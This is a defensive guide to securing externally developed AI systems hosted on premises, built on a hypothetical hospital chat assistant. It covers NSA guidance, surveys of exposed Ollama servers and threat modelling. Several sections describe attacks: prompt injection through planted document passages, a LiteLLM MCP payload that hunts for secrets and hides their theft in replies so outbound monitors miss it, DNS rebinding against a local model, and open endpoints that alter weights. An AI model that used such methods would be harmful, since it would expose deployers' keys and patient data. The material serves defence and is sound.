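# Securing the environment in which an externally developed AI system is deployed

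## What a deployer takes on when it hosts someone else's AI system

An organisation can use another company's AI model by sending questions over the internet to the provider's data centre, where the model runs. Or it can install the model on machines it controls, either in its own building (on premises) or in a private cloud, which is cloud capacity that no other customer shares. An organisation that installs the model this way is a deployer, and the party that designed and built the AI system is its primary developer. The deployment environment consists of the networks, machines, accounts and services in which the system runs.

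Deployers that host an externally developed AI system often do so to keep confidential documents inside their own network, or to avoid depending on one provider's prices and terms. They take over security work that the provider would otherwise do. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and six partner agencies wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) for these deployers.

### Which duties move to the deployer

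Under Microsoft's division of responsibility, customers are always responsible for their data, their endpoints (the laptops and phones that people work on), their accounts, and the management of who has access to what. For its hosted AI services, Microsoft takes on the infrastructure, the hosting of the model and a set of platform-level safeguards. When customers use their own data centre, Microsoft says "you own the whole stack", which means everything from the locks on the server room to the settings of the chat page.

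Some arrangements fall in between, such as renting bare machines from a cloud company and installing the model on them. To show who is responsible for what, Microsoft divides an AI application into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application that people see, and the use they make of it. A deployer that runs the model itself has work in all three. In the platform layer, it is easy to overlook the filters for malicious inputs and harmful outputs. Microsoft builds these into its hosted services, but a deployer that downloads a bare model has to supply its own. Microsoft advises customers to start with finished products because these require the least expertise. That reason is sound, although Microsoft sells those products.

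Companies that make self-hosted AI software divide responsibility in much the same way. Aleph Alpha's *Shared responsibility model* covers PhariaAI, which customers install on their own servers. The company develops the software, scans it for vulnerabilities and issues security patches. The customer manages the hardware, operating systems, networks, access rights, monitoring and backups, and installs the patches. A flaw that the company has already fixed can therefore stay open for months in a deployment where nobody is responsible for updates. Aleph Alpha describes this division as a guide, not a legal contract, so a deployer who wants to hold the company to it has to check the actual agreement.

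LiteLLM's *Shared Responsibility Model* has a similar table for an AI gateway, a service that routes requests between applications and models and often holds the keys to the models. The makers are responsible for the product's documented behaviour and for security patches, though only for versions they still support. The deployer is responsible for the machines the gateway runs on, any code it adds, and faults in the installation package if it builds its own instead of using the official one.

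Sometimes the deployer takes on a duty as basic as turning on the protections. Qdrant is a database that AI applications use to search documents. According to Qdrant's *Security & Access Control*, the version the company hosts has its protections on by default. A copy that a customer installs accepts requests from anyone who can reach it over any of the machine's network connections, until the customer changes the settings.

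A fresh copy of Qdrant has no authentication, so it doesn't check who is making a request. A person can prove their identity with a password or a physical security key, while a program usually uses an API key, a long secret string that it sends with each request. Authorisation determines what that person or program may do. In Qdrant, an administrator's key permits every operation, a read-only key permits searches, and narrower keys give access to a single collection of documents.

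A firewall is a device or program that allows or blocks network connections according to rules about their source and destination. It can keep outsiders away from a database that has no authentication, but it can't detect whether someone has taken over a machine that is permitted to connect. Zero trust is a design rule that addresses this weakness. Designers assume that an intruder may already be inside the network, so they never treat a request's place in the network as a reason to trust it. Under this rule, the database requires a key even from a machine in the next rack.

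### The parts of an installation, and what an attacker gains from each

A hypothetical hospital group has a chat assistant that staff use to ask questions about internal documents, such as infection-control procedures, rota rules and purchasing contracts. The group's clinical informatics team, which is outside the IT department, runs the assistant. It uses an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers learned in training) for anyone to download. The developer has no contract with the hospital group. The team also has an account with a commercial model provider for when the local model is busy or down.

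When a nurse types a question, the chat application checks her login and searches the document database for relevant passages. It attaches those passages to the question and sends the whole text to the AI gateway. The gateway normally passes the text to the inference server, the program that loads the model weights and produces the answer, which runs on a machine with graphics processors (GPUs). If the inference server doesn't respond, the gateway sends the text to the outside provider. The weights are kept in a model store, which is a file server. Every night an indexing job copies new documents from the hospital's file share into the document database. Each component also has a management interface, the pages or programming endpoints that administrators use to configure it.

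| Opens the connection | Receives it | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Staff browsers on the hospital network | Chat application | Questions and answers |
| Chat application | Staff login service | Login checks |
| Chat application | Document database | Searches, and the passages found |
| Chat application | AI gateway | The question with passages attached |
| AI gateway | Inference server | The same text, and the model's answer |
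| AI gateway | Outside model provider, over the internet | The same text, with the provider's key, when the local model is unavailable |
| Inference server | Model store | Model weights, at start-up |
| Indexing job | File share and document database | New and changed documents |
| Model store | Public download site, over the internet | New versions of the model |
| Administrators' computers | Management interfaces | Settings, keys and updates |

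Two of these connections go out to the internet, and the system needs no inbound connections from it. Any component that accepts connections from the internet is therefore misconfigured.

An attacker who takes over the chat application can read what staff ask. The document collection contains no patient records, but nurses in a hurry will type patient details into their questions whatever the policy says. Those details go with the question to every later component. The attacker also gains the application's access rights, so he can search the document database and send requests to the gateway as the application.

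The gateway is worth more to an attacker because it holds the keys. Microsoft (2026) investigated three intrusions into AI installations, including one through a LiteLLM gateway. In that intrusion, the attackers collected keys for outside model providers, the gateway's master key, and the address and password of its database, then used the password to read more keys from the database. In the hospital, a thief with the provider's key could run his own queries at the group's expense. Microsoft recommends treating a gateway as a "Tier-0" store of secrets, a label that security teams reserve for systems that control everyone else's access. Microsoft sells products for detecting such attacks and has an interest in making the danger sound large, but its account of this intrusion rests on recorded commands that show what the attackers were looking for.

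Intruders can also make money from a deployer's computing power. In two of the three cases, they installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. The deployer pays for the electricity and its AI system answers more slowly, but the mining program also proves that an outsider can run whatever they like on the server.

Someone who can reach an inference server may not need to break into it. vLLM's *Security*, the documentation of an open-source inference server, warns operators not to rely on its API key alone, because the key protects only some of the addresses at which the server answers. A caller with no key can use the others to query the model, halt it, or call the function that updates its weights. Operators have to close this gap themselves, and the documentation recommends a firewall and a reverse proxy, a server in front that passes on only approved kinds of request. Halting the model would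 annoy the hospital's staff, but altering its weights would be far worse, because the assistant could go on giving fluent answers about infection control, some of them wrong.

The document database contains copies of internal documents, and the copies don't automatically keep the originals' permissions. A contract that only the purchasing department can open on the file share may be readable by anyone with access to the database. An attacker with write access can plant a passage for the model to repeat as fact. The passage could also contain instructions for the model to follow, an attack called prompt injection.

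How much the model store matters depends on the model. NSA and its partners call weights "a particularly critical component" because they embody the computing power, data and methods that went into training. That is a strong reason to guard against theft when a developer has entrusted a deployer with secret weights. The hospital's weights are on a public website, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing them unless the informatics team has trained the model further on internal documents. The hospital instead has to prevent somebody from replacing the file.

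Management interfaces give an attacker the widest reach. In one intrusion that Microsoft describes, attackers most likely bypassed the login to Kestra, a service that runs scheduled jobs like the hospital's nightly indexing, then defined their own job and had the service run it. That job gave them access to the control channel of the software that ran several programs side by side on the machine. They used it to read the other programs' settings, where administrators often keep passwords. Microsoft also found that intruders had altered the settings code of RAGFlow, a document system, to copy any provider key an administrator entered afterwards. Administrators would have had to remove that code before changing the keys, or it would have copied the new ones too.

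For this hospital, the gateway and the document database deserve attention first if the concern is theft, while all four components, including the inference server and the model store, deserve equal priority if the concern is wrong answers.

### The April 2024 guidance

NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center led the work on the guidance. Its co-authors were the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. All seven are agencies of the Five Eyes countries, which share intelligence with one another. The center appears as the Super Intelligence Security Center in October 2026 documents, including an NSA press release (2026).

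The guidance is voluntary, though a contract or a regulator can make the same measures compulsory. In its notice of publication, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, CISA "encourages" organisations to review the guidance and apply it where it fits. In its press release, NSA (2024) names a narrower readership, the owners of US national security systems and defence companies.

The guidance from NSA and its partners is for organisations that deploy and operate externally developed AI systems on premises or in a private cloud, "especially those in high-threat, high-value environments". It excludes organisations that only use AI systems deployed by others. It therefore covers the hospital group's local model and the gateway that holds the outside provider's key, but not the group's account with that provider. Hospitals were not the readers NSA had first in mind, but a hospital has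 confidential data and a service that people depend on, and little in the text is specific to defence.

The guidance has three parts. The first concerns the deployment environment. The second concerns the AI system itself: checking model files before use, securing the interfaces it exposes, watching its behaviour and protecting its weights. The third deals with operation and maintenance, from access control and staff training to outside audits, updates, backups and deletion. The first part, "Secure the deployment environment", has four headings:

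- "Manage deployment environment governance" deals with who is responsible, how much risk the organisation accepts, and what it should require of the developer, including a threat model (a written account of how an attacker could harm the system and which defences exist).
- "Ensure a robust deployment environment architecture" deals with protection at the boundary between the AI system and the rest of the IT environment, access to the weights, the safety of data sources, and zero trust.
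- "Harden deployment environment configurations" asks for isolation of the programs that run models, firewalls that admit only listed connections, prompt patching, encryption and strong login.
- "Protect deployment networks from threats" deals with noticing a break-in and cutting off access fast.

Most of this is ordinary IT security, and the agencies acknowledge that existing best practices apply to AI systems too. The text is short, and many items are only one or two sentences long. It includes no figures for how much any measure reduces the risk, so a deployer with a small budget gets limited help in deciding what to do first. The agencies also say little about AI agents (models that take actions as well as answering questions), which got separate guidance in May 2026.

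The guidance ties many items to CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a list of minimum practices, through codes such as "CPG 2.F". These codes refer to an older edition of the list. CISA published a new edition, *Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure*, in 2025. It moved some goals and dropped others as separate entries, according to the software vendor Tandem. One of the dropped entries is 3.A, which the guidance cites for detecting incidents. The guidance is still in use, and TechInformed reported that newer joint guidance on AI supply chains refers readers to it.

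### Who answers for what

NSA and its partners give as their first example of good governance making one person accountable for both the security of the AI system and the organisation's cyber security in general. They don't argue for this, but the hospital example shows why it matters. If the head of informatics were accountable for the assistant and the head of security for everything else, both would be responsible for the gateway's outbound connection, because it is part of both the assistant and the network. Each could then reasonably assume that the other had checked it. The informatics team can still run the assistant, as long as one named person is accountable for its security and has the authority to switch it off.

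Where a team outside IT runs the system, the agencies want it to work with the IT department to identify the deployment environment and confirm that it meets the organisation's IT standards. This suits the hospital, since informatics teams do set up servers by themselves. But if the hospital's standards date from before it owned an inference server, they may not mention one, and the IT department could correctly confirm that a machine meets them even though its control functions are open to the whole building.

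The agencies also ask the organisation to assess and document the threats, their potential impact and its acceptance of the risk. The risk must be tolerable for both the organisation as a whole and the particular environment that hosts the system. The agencies don't prescribe a format for the record. For its fallback, the hospital might record that questions, sometimes containing patient details, go to an outside company whenever the local model is down; that a leak there would expose patients; that the gateway will remove patient numbers first; and that a named director accepts the remaining risk until a set date. Without such a record, the hospital would still be sending patient details to an outside company, but nobody would have knowingly decided to do so. The agencies also want every other party's role documented, especially where different people manage the AI system and the IT environment.

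They say less about what the developer owes the deployer, beyond the threat model and a reminder to think about security when drafting contracts. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), also voluntary, is more specific. It separates "Developers" from "System Operators", a term that covers deployers. Developers should tell operators about threats they can't resolve, test what they release, and publish cryptographic hashes, short file fingerprints that operators can use to check that their copy is genuine. Operators should run their own tests before the system goes live, plan how to recover from attacks on it, and justify in writing any use of a poorly documented model. Both have to control access and prepare for incidents.

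The UK government concedes that some of the code's duties for developers fit open-source models less well, so the hospital can't count on help from a developer that only published its model's weights online. The code also counts anyone who adapts a model as a developer. If the informatics team trains the model further on the hospital's own documents, the team takes on the developer's duties as well, and the original developer's published hashes will no longer match the file the team runs.

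## How AI servers come to be open to the internet, and what surveys have found

The hospital's assistant needs no inbound connections from the internet, but many AI servers elsewhere accept them, often without checking who is connecting. This can happen when an administrator changes one setting for a sensible reason and nothing else on the network blocks the connections.

### Software that assumes a trusted network

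A server program listens for connections at a port, a numbered entry point on a machine. It can listen on all of the machine's network interfaces or only on some. The loopback address, 127.0.0.1, always means the machine itself, so a program that listens only there receives nothing from other computers. A program set to 0.0.0.0 listens on every network interface the machine has.

Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, listens on 127.0.0.1, port 11434, by default, according to its documentation. Operators can change the address with the OLLAMA_HOST setting. If the hospital used Ollama as its inference server, the informatics team would have to change it, because the gateway runs on a different machine and could not reach the server at the default address. Entering 0.0.0.0 would get the assistant working at once, but it would also open the server to every other machine that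 can reach it, and Ollama's local interface has no login. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, points out that anyone who reaches a public port can list, use, download, copy or create models.

If the machine has only a private address behind the hospital's firewall, the server is exposed only to the hospital's network. On a rented cloud machine with a public address, the same setting can expose the server to the whole internet.

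Docker, which runs programs in separate containers, can leave a port open even when the operator believes a firewall has closed it. Ollama's example Docker command makes port 11434 reachable from outside the machine. Blocking the port with ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, does not close it, because Docker routes the traffic past ufw's rules. If no other machine needs the model, Cornelißen recommends tying the port to 127.0.0.1 in the Docker command.

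Operators also copy the setting from other people's instructions. Drupal's *How to set up a provider*, for people adding AI to Drupal websites, includes steps to start Ollama on 0.0.0.0 and add a firewall rule that accepts connections to port 11434 from any address. A script in NCI Frederick's *Using Ollama as an LLM endpoint on FRCE*, for users of a research computing cluster, also uses 0.0.0.0. That may be quite safe on a closed cluster, since the network around the server determines whether a stranger can reach it.

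In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) describe a recurring pattern in which makers of AI serving software assume it will run on a trusted network and leave the operator to isolate it. When the operator doesn't, the server is predictably exposed, and Hammouchi and Lenzini think carelessness alone doesn't explain this. The assumption does little harm on a researcher's laptop, but a deployer can easily miss it because the server works just as well without isolation.

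Ray, a program that spreads AI work over many machines, has a dashboard with no login by design. According to its documentation, protection should come from a firewall around the whole cluster. In 2024 the security company Oligo described a campaign it named ShadowRay, which it called the first known attack campaign against AI workloads. The attackers used Ray's open interface to run their own code on other people's clusters.

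### The 2025 survey of 320,102 services

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, looked for public installations of 15 frameworks used to run large language models (LLMs) or build applications on them. They searched FOFA, a search engine that indexes machines on the internet, for each framework's usual port, words in its page titles, and replies such as "Ollama is running". They tested the searches against known installations and checked a subset of the results by hand. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services, of which 155,423 were Ollama. The paper sometimes gives the total as 320,012, but the counts for the 15 frameworks add up to 320,102.

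The researchers then collected 158 API endpoints, the addresses at which these programs accept particular requests, from the frameworks' documentation. They sent requests without credentials to a sample of the services for each framework, aiming for a margin of error of five percentage points. Two frameworks dropped out because their endpoints vary too much between installations. Results for eight of the other 13 were:

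| Framework | Use | Services found | Sampled services that answered without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Runs models | 155,423 | 309 of 384 (80%) |
| Open WebUI | Chat page, often in front of Ollama | 37,242 | 2 of 381 (0.5%) |
| Jan | Chat program | 28,445 | 5 of 380 (1.3%) |
| Jupyter Notebook | Runs programmers' code from a web page | 24,531 | 53 of 379 (14%) |
| ComfyUI | Builds image-generation workflows | 15,219 | 42 of 375 (11%) |
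| Gradio | Makes shareable demonstrations | 9,729 | 60 of 370 (16%) |
| vLLM | Runs models | 6,077 | 10 of 362 (2.8%) |
| Llamafile | Runs a model from a single file | 39 | 29 of 36 (81%) |

Scaling the 13 samples up to all the services found gives an estimate of about 133,000 that answered without a login, more than nine in ten of them running Ollama. The survey is therefore much better evidence about Ollama than about self-hosted AI in general. Hou and colleagues blame permissive defaults and describe Ollama as public by default. According to Ollama's documentation, an ordinary installation is not, though their description is more accurate for people who follow the Docker example.

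Among the sampled Ollama services, 75% answered a request to list their models, 67% a request to download a new one, and 57% a request to generate text. Fewer answered requests to delete a model (28%) or create one (9%). An answer doesn't prove that the operation would have worked, since the researchers sent only read-only requests and can't have actually deleted any models.

Only 2% of the sampled services gave their version number, which Hou and colleagues attribute to operators hardening their servers. But Ollama's interface has no login for any function, so a server that lists its models to a stranger should normally give its version too. The low figure more likely comes from how the study sent or scored its requests, which makes the differences between single functions less reliable than the overall 80%.

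The survey also found that 129,811 services, just over 40%, used plain HTTP. Plain HTTP is unencrypted, so anyone on the network path can read the questions, the answers and any key sent with them. Encryption and login are separate protections, and a service may have either one without the other.

One machine can account for many of the services in this count. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under one domain name, nellasushi.es, on just two internet addresses. They suspect automated installation from a template, but decoys that imitate many AI products would look much the same. Some entries may not be AI services. The listed signs for Jan are port 3000, which many unrelated web applications use, and a page title containing the letters "Jan". False matches could explain why so few of the sampled Jan services answered.

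Other owners leave a service open on purpose. Gradio is designed for making demonstrations that people can share, so the owner of a Gradio page without a login may have wanted it to be public. The survey can't distinguish these pages from those left open by mistake.

### Why later counts disagree

Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reported in September that researchers at Mysterium VPN had found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate. Mysterium VPN sells a privacy service and publishes research about exposed data on its blog, including Zukas (2026), *What's Inside the World's Open Buckets*, on cloud storage that anyone can open. The company gains customers when people worry about the open internet, so what the 2% measures deserves a close look.

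An HTTP authentication gate requires credentials before the server serves any content. Many applications, such as Open WebUI, instead show everyone a page with their own login form. A stranger can load that page but can't use the model behind it, yet a test for HTTP gates would count the application as having none. The remaining 98% is therefore an upper limit on the share that strangers could use, and the true figure could be far lower. However, a login doesn't protect a server if everyone knows the key. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) found that nearly one in ten of some 3,000 public LiteLLM gateways accepted a default master key or required no login.

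Intruder, a security company, sent "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers, and 31% replied. That is well below the 57% that Hou and colleagues recorded for text generation, even though Intruder tested only servers that listed a model. Intruder sees an upward trend from the 18% in Cisco research from September 2025, but two results from companies that chose their servers separately can't establish a trend.

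Counts of open Ollama servers vary even more. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a mapping project with the scanning company Censys, put the number at about 175,000 hosts in early 2026. On 10 November 2026 the security company Rapid7 found 7,675, according to Cornelißen. A search engine's index or a long mapping project can include addresses that have since gone offline or changed hands, while Rapid7 reported the servers it found open in a scan on one day. The difference between the counts therefore doesn't show that operators closed 95% of the servers in between.

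Repeated counts by the same scanner give better evidence of a trend. Underhill (2026), in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*, reported that exposures rose by more than 60% over nine months. Exposure is probably growing, although decoys could account for some of the increase.

Rapid7's scan found signs that a stranger had accessed 4,209 of the 7,675 servers, or 54.8%, in their lists of models. The most common signs, on 3,091 servers, were entries with names like "zzvitals-beacon", some of which included the server's own address. On 1,817 servers, including some of those 3,091, there were models that came from a bare internet address. When a server fetches a model from a stranger's address, the stranger learns that the server accepts commands and can open outbound connections. Some of the signs dated from June and were still there in November, so nobody had cleaned up those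 servers for about five months.

On 55 servers, the names contained encoded file paths, such as the path to the machine's password file. The paths show which files the intruders wanted, but there is no proof that they obtained them. Rapid7 also found that 79% of the servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the owner of such a server has signed in to an Ollama account on it, a stranger could use that account through the server without exploiting any flaw. Rapid7 sent no requests to the models, so it doesn't know how many owners had signed in.

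### Who calls at an open server

A honeypot is a decoy set up to attract attackers and record what they do. Hammouchi and Lenzini built InferD to imitate 14 AI services on one machine. Nine are programs that organisations host themselves, including Ollama, vLLM, LiteLLM and Qdrant, and five are commercial providers' interfaces. InferD has no model, answers every request with a prepared reply and never runs anything a visitor sends. An operating system rule also blocks new outbound connections in case of a bug.

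Before putting it online, they defined five classes of attacker to design against. The classes are assumptions about who might come, so the traffic can be set beside them:

| Class | Expected behaviour | Recorded over eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate scanners | Send a few fixed requests and rarely return | 71% of addresses sent a single request |
| Fingerprinters | List models and versions to catalogue what is available | Requests for the model list or the front page made up 64% of the total |
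| Credential abusers | Try stolen or guessed keys | Nobody used a key that the researchers had planted |
| Exploit operators | Send attacks written for particular flaws | 601 requests carried a program for stealing credentials |
| Agentic actors | Hold long sessions and call tools | No session with several tool calls |

InferD ran on a single server from May to July 2026 and recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, the first within hours. The two empty results are weak evidence, because the researchers hadn't leaked their planted keys anywhere that thieves would find them, and a capable attacker could notice that the replies came too fast for a real model.

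The 601 requests are the most important finding for a deployer with a gateway. They came from three addresses and used a LiteLLM feature that checks whether an outside tool works. The tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to other software. When the tool runs on the gateway's machine, the caller supplies the command that starts it, which can be any command. The command in these requests would have started a Python program hidden in encoded text.

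The program was built to search the settings of every running process for about 80 named secrets, including keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud. It would then read LiteLLM's configuration file and the folders where containers keep secrets. After that, it would request the machine's own identity from the cloud provider and use it to open the organisation's password stores. Intruders also took keys from the LiteLLM gateway in the Microsoft case that Gund and Maniath (2026) describe in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*.

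Unusually, the program would send the secrets out in its reply to the attacker's own request, disguised as the description of a tool. A monitor that watches for suspicious outbound connections would miss that reply, though blocking outbound traffic could still keep the program from reaching the cloud password stores. Someone was evidently still developing the program, since a second version appeared three days after the first, with added modules for Microsoft's cloud and for Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines.

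Hammouchi and Lenzini present the deployment as a test of their instrument, and three addresses can't show how common the attack is. However, decoys run by the security company Wiz also recorded credential theft and remote commands, along with cryptocurrency mining and prompt injection, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

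*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports on 14 decoys that imitated Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM. Over four weeks from late October, they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests just checked what was on the server, and only around 6% of the addresses ever sent a request to generate anything. Lenhard's company, Vectoral, sells fraud detection and set up the decoys to supply data to its product, but the traffic resembles InferD's.

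The most common check on the models was a riddle about sheep in a barn, with new numbers each time so that a canned answer would fail. Lenhard's results suggest that people who want free use of a model routinely test whether it can reason, which Hammouchi and Lenzini had expected only sophisticated attackers to do. InferD's prepared replies would have failed these tests. Some visitors also tried to replace the model being served.

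Decoys like these also distort the surveys. Lenhard's servers are designed to look open, so a scanner that finds them would probably count them as 14 more servers left open through carelessness. A survey that counts services could count InferD's one machine several times. The decoys in these two studies are too few to account for tens of thousands of entries, but other companies run decoys too.

### Servers that internet scans miss

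Scans can miss machines that are on the internet. Researchers can try all of the roughly four billion addresses in IPv4, the older address system, but the newer one, IPv6, has far too many, so they have to choose where to look. In *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) picked promising blocks of addresses and found 281.9 million active devices at the edges of networks in 73 countries and regions. They included AI serving tools as a case study because strangers might be able to use them. A deployer that has closed a port on its IPv4 address may have left the same port open on its IPv6 address.

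Surveys also can't measure how many AI servers are open only to machines inside an organisation. If the hospital's inference server listens on 0.0.0.0 behind a working firewall, these counts will miss it, but any computer in the building that can reach it can use it, including one an intruder has taken over.

The intruder may not need to take over the computer. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a weakness in Nvidia's NemoClaw, a package for running AI agents. When NemoClaw uses Ollama on a Windows machine, it leaves Ollama's interface open without a login. An attacker could reach it by DNS rebinding, in which the victim opens the attacker's web page and the attacker then changes the site's registered address to one inside the victim's network. The browser still treats it as the same site, so code on the page can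 send commands to the internal server. The attacker could use this to give the model lasting instructions, even though a scan from the internet would find no open port.

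## Obtaining a threat model from the developer and using it

Software that assumes a trusted network does less harm when the deployer knows about the assumption. The developer can record this assumption in a threat model, which also describes what the system must protect, who might attack it and how, which defences exist, and what the developer leaves to others.

NSA and its partners tell deployers to require a threat model from the primary developer. The deployment team should use it as a guide when choosing security measures, assessing threats and planning mitigations. The agencies also want the team to look in it for gaps in the protection around the AI system. For example, they would limit access to the model weights to a few privileged users under two-person control, so that nobody can act alone. The hospital group's weights are public, so it could apply the same rule to replacing the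 file instead of reading it.

The agencies don't say what a threat model should contain, what form it should take, or what to do when a developer has none. A developer could therefore meet the request with very little. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) describes a hypothetical extreme, a single sentence announcing that the developer has dealt with every threat it found. A deployer couldn't plan a defence from that, so it has to specify what it wants when it asks.

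### What a usable threat model contains

Loren Kohnfelder and Adam Shostack are security engineers who have each written a book on designing secure software. They accept a threat model in any format, provided it covers what the team is building, what could go wrong, what the team is doing about it and how well that worked. An analysis paper may qualify, and so may a guide for operators or the rules of a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A deployer should ask for these items:

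- The assets, meaning whatever the system has to protect. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds correct answers and users' trust to the usual data and passwords, because teams often neglect them.
- A data-flow diagram of the components, the connections between them and the trust boundaries, the lines across which a component has to check what it receives. Kohnfelder and Shostack compare two infusion pumps, one that sends its logs only to the manufacturer's cloud and one that lets the hospital choose where to store them. A buyer could see that difference in a diagram at a glance.
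- The attackers the developer considered and those it excluded. A developer might exclude anyone with physical access to the machine, or an administrator who turns against the employer.
- The threats, including those the developer believes it has fully dealt with. If it leaves these out, the deployer can't tell whether the developer solved a problem or never thought of it.
- The defences that come with the product, in enough detail to show their limits. A check on the format of incoming requests, for example, stops malformed ones but not a well-formed request with a harmful purpose.
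- The assumptions about the environment, such as "only the gateway can reach this port".
- The risks that remain when all the defences work.
- The product version that the document covers, and its date.

The exclusions and assumptions deserve the closest reading, because they amount to a list of work for the deployer. Developers may be tempted to leave out threats they can't stop. *Rationalizing threat models* recommends naming them, on the grounds that people who convince themselves that something isn't a problem are slow to notice when a solution appears. The paper speculates that trust in perimeter firewalls delayed the move to encrypted logins and zero trust, but acknowledges having no evidence for this.

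The shared-responsibility tables from Aleph Alpha and LiteLLM contain some of these items. *Publish your threat model!* reproduces an exchange in which Matin Mavaddat, a critic of Shostack's proposal, says such tables define who is accountable for what but leave out the detailed list of threats. Shostack asks in reply how many threats and controls someone would have to add before the table became a threat model. A deployer can start with the table without settling that question, and ask the supplier for the missing items.

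### Ways of finding threats

Published lists of threats help a team look beyond the attacks that happen to come to mind. STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999, names six kinds of threat to consider for each part of a data-flow diagram. Here it is for a single connection in the hospital:

| Kind of threat | Between the gateway and the inference server |
|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | Another machine poses as the gateway |
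| Tampering | Someone alters an answer on its way back |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | The server's log names only the gateway, so nobody can prove who asked a question |
| Information disclosure | Someone on the network reads unencrypted questions |
| Denial of service | A caller halts the model |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining extra rights) | A caller who may only ask questions reaches the function that updates the weights |

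STRIDE works well for connections like this one but poorly for prompt injection. A planted passage comes from the hospital's own database, over a permitted connection and in the correct format. An analyst could classify it as tampering, but only if they knew that models may obey instructions in the text they read. STRIDE also has no category for a wrong answer that no attacker caused.

MITRE ATLAS fills part of the first gap. It is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. It groups techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve, such as getting in or taking data out, and includes case studies. The hospital's team can consider whether each technique would work on the assistant. Because the catalogue covers attacks in general, the team has to study its own system to discover that the copies of purchasing contracts in the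 document database have lost their original permissions.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, publishes shorter aids. NSA and its partners cite two of them, a governance checklist for language models and a top ten for machine learning, but don't explain how to use either. OWASP also has a top ten for applications built on language models, which ranks prompt injection first. A team can work through ten headings in a morning. However, the lists concentrate on weaknesses specific to AI, and no heading in the 2025 language-model list covers servers that answer requests without a login, a fault that surveys found on many Ollama machines.

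According to Microsoft, the older methods need additions for AI because the same input can produce different outputs, models tend to follow whatever instructions they receive, and tools and memory let one failure spread to other components. Microsoft therefore treats the point where an application assembles the prompt as a security boundary. In the hospital, this is where the chat application adds database passages to the nurse's question. A firewall can't guard this boundary because it lies inside a single program.

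Microsoft also wants teams to set priorities by impact alone and to use likelihood only to decide how to respond. It argues that a fault seen once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global service. This argument is weaker for a hospital where staff ask 5,000 questions a day, because the same fault would occur about once in 200 days. That is still too often if the answer concerns how to isolate an infectious patient, so the hospital also has reason to rank its worst outcomes by impact.

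### Eight threats to the hospital's assistant

The hospital's team can combine its diagram with these lists. The developers' assumptions below are hypothetical, though those for the inference server and document database resemble what the makers of vLLM and Qdrant publish.

| Threat | Boundary crossed | Developer's stated assumption | Hospital's control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder on a ward computer sends commands to the inference server | Staff network to AI servers | Only the gateway can reach the server | Admit connections from the gateway alone | An intruder who controls the gateway |
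| A member of staff reads a restricted contract through the assistant | Chat application to document database | Anyone who may search may read everything | Index only documents that all staff may open | Someone saves a contract in the wrong folder |
| A planted passage makes the model give false infection-control advice | File share to the model's input | The deployer vets the documents | Index only folders with named editors; show the source beside the answer | A thief uses an editor's account |
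| A thief copies the outside provider's key | Administrators' computers to the gateway's management interface | Only administrators can reach the interface | Restrict the interface to their computers; cap spending | Misuse up to the cap |
| Patient details go to the outside provider | Gateway to internet | The deployer decides what may leave | Remove patient numbers before sending | Names and descriptions in ordinary sentences |
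| Someone replaces the model file | Download site to model store | The deployer compares the file with the published hash | Check the hash; require two people to approve a new file | A fault that was already in the developer's file |
| A flood of long questions overloads the local model | Staff browsers to chat application | The application limits each caller | Limit questions per login | Slow answers at busy times |
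| A nurse follows a confident wrong answer | Assistant to patient care | Users check answers against the source | Link to the source; block questions about doses | Staff in a hurry don't check |

The threats affect one another. When the local model is overloaded, the gateway sends questions to the outside provider, so a flood of questions also sends more patient information out of the hospital. Someone who considered each row separately could miss this. The hospital could have the gateway return an error when the local model is busy, and use the provider only during a planned shutdown.

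The threat in the last row involves no attacker. Microsoft calls this accidental misuse and includes it in threat modelling because people tend to overestimate AI systems and accept their errors. A security team may regard wrong answers as somebody else's job, so it makes sense to give that row a named owner on the clinical side.

For every assumption, the team should ask who makes it true and how anyone would notice if it stopped being true. Suppose the threat model assumes that only the gateway can reach the inference server, but the informatics team connected the server to the ordinary staff network. A scan from the internet would not reveal the problem, but any ward computer could connect to the server. So could the company that services the hospital's scanners, because it has remote access to the same network. The team's tests through the chat page would all pass, because the missing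 restriction doesn't affect people who use the system properly. Adding an API key would only partly help, since vLLM's key leaves some of the server's endpoints unprotected.

Someone has to try the connection from a ward computer to find this fault. Until the hospital adds a network rule that blocks the connection, the remaining risk in the table's first row should include every computer on the staff network and every outside company with access to that network.

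### When no threat model comes

The developer of the hospital's open-weight model has no obligation to give the hospital a threat model. The informatics team can ask the project's security contact for one, but it shouldn't wait for a reply before starting its own analysis. The team can reconstruct much of what it needs from public documents.

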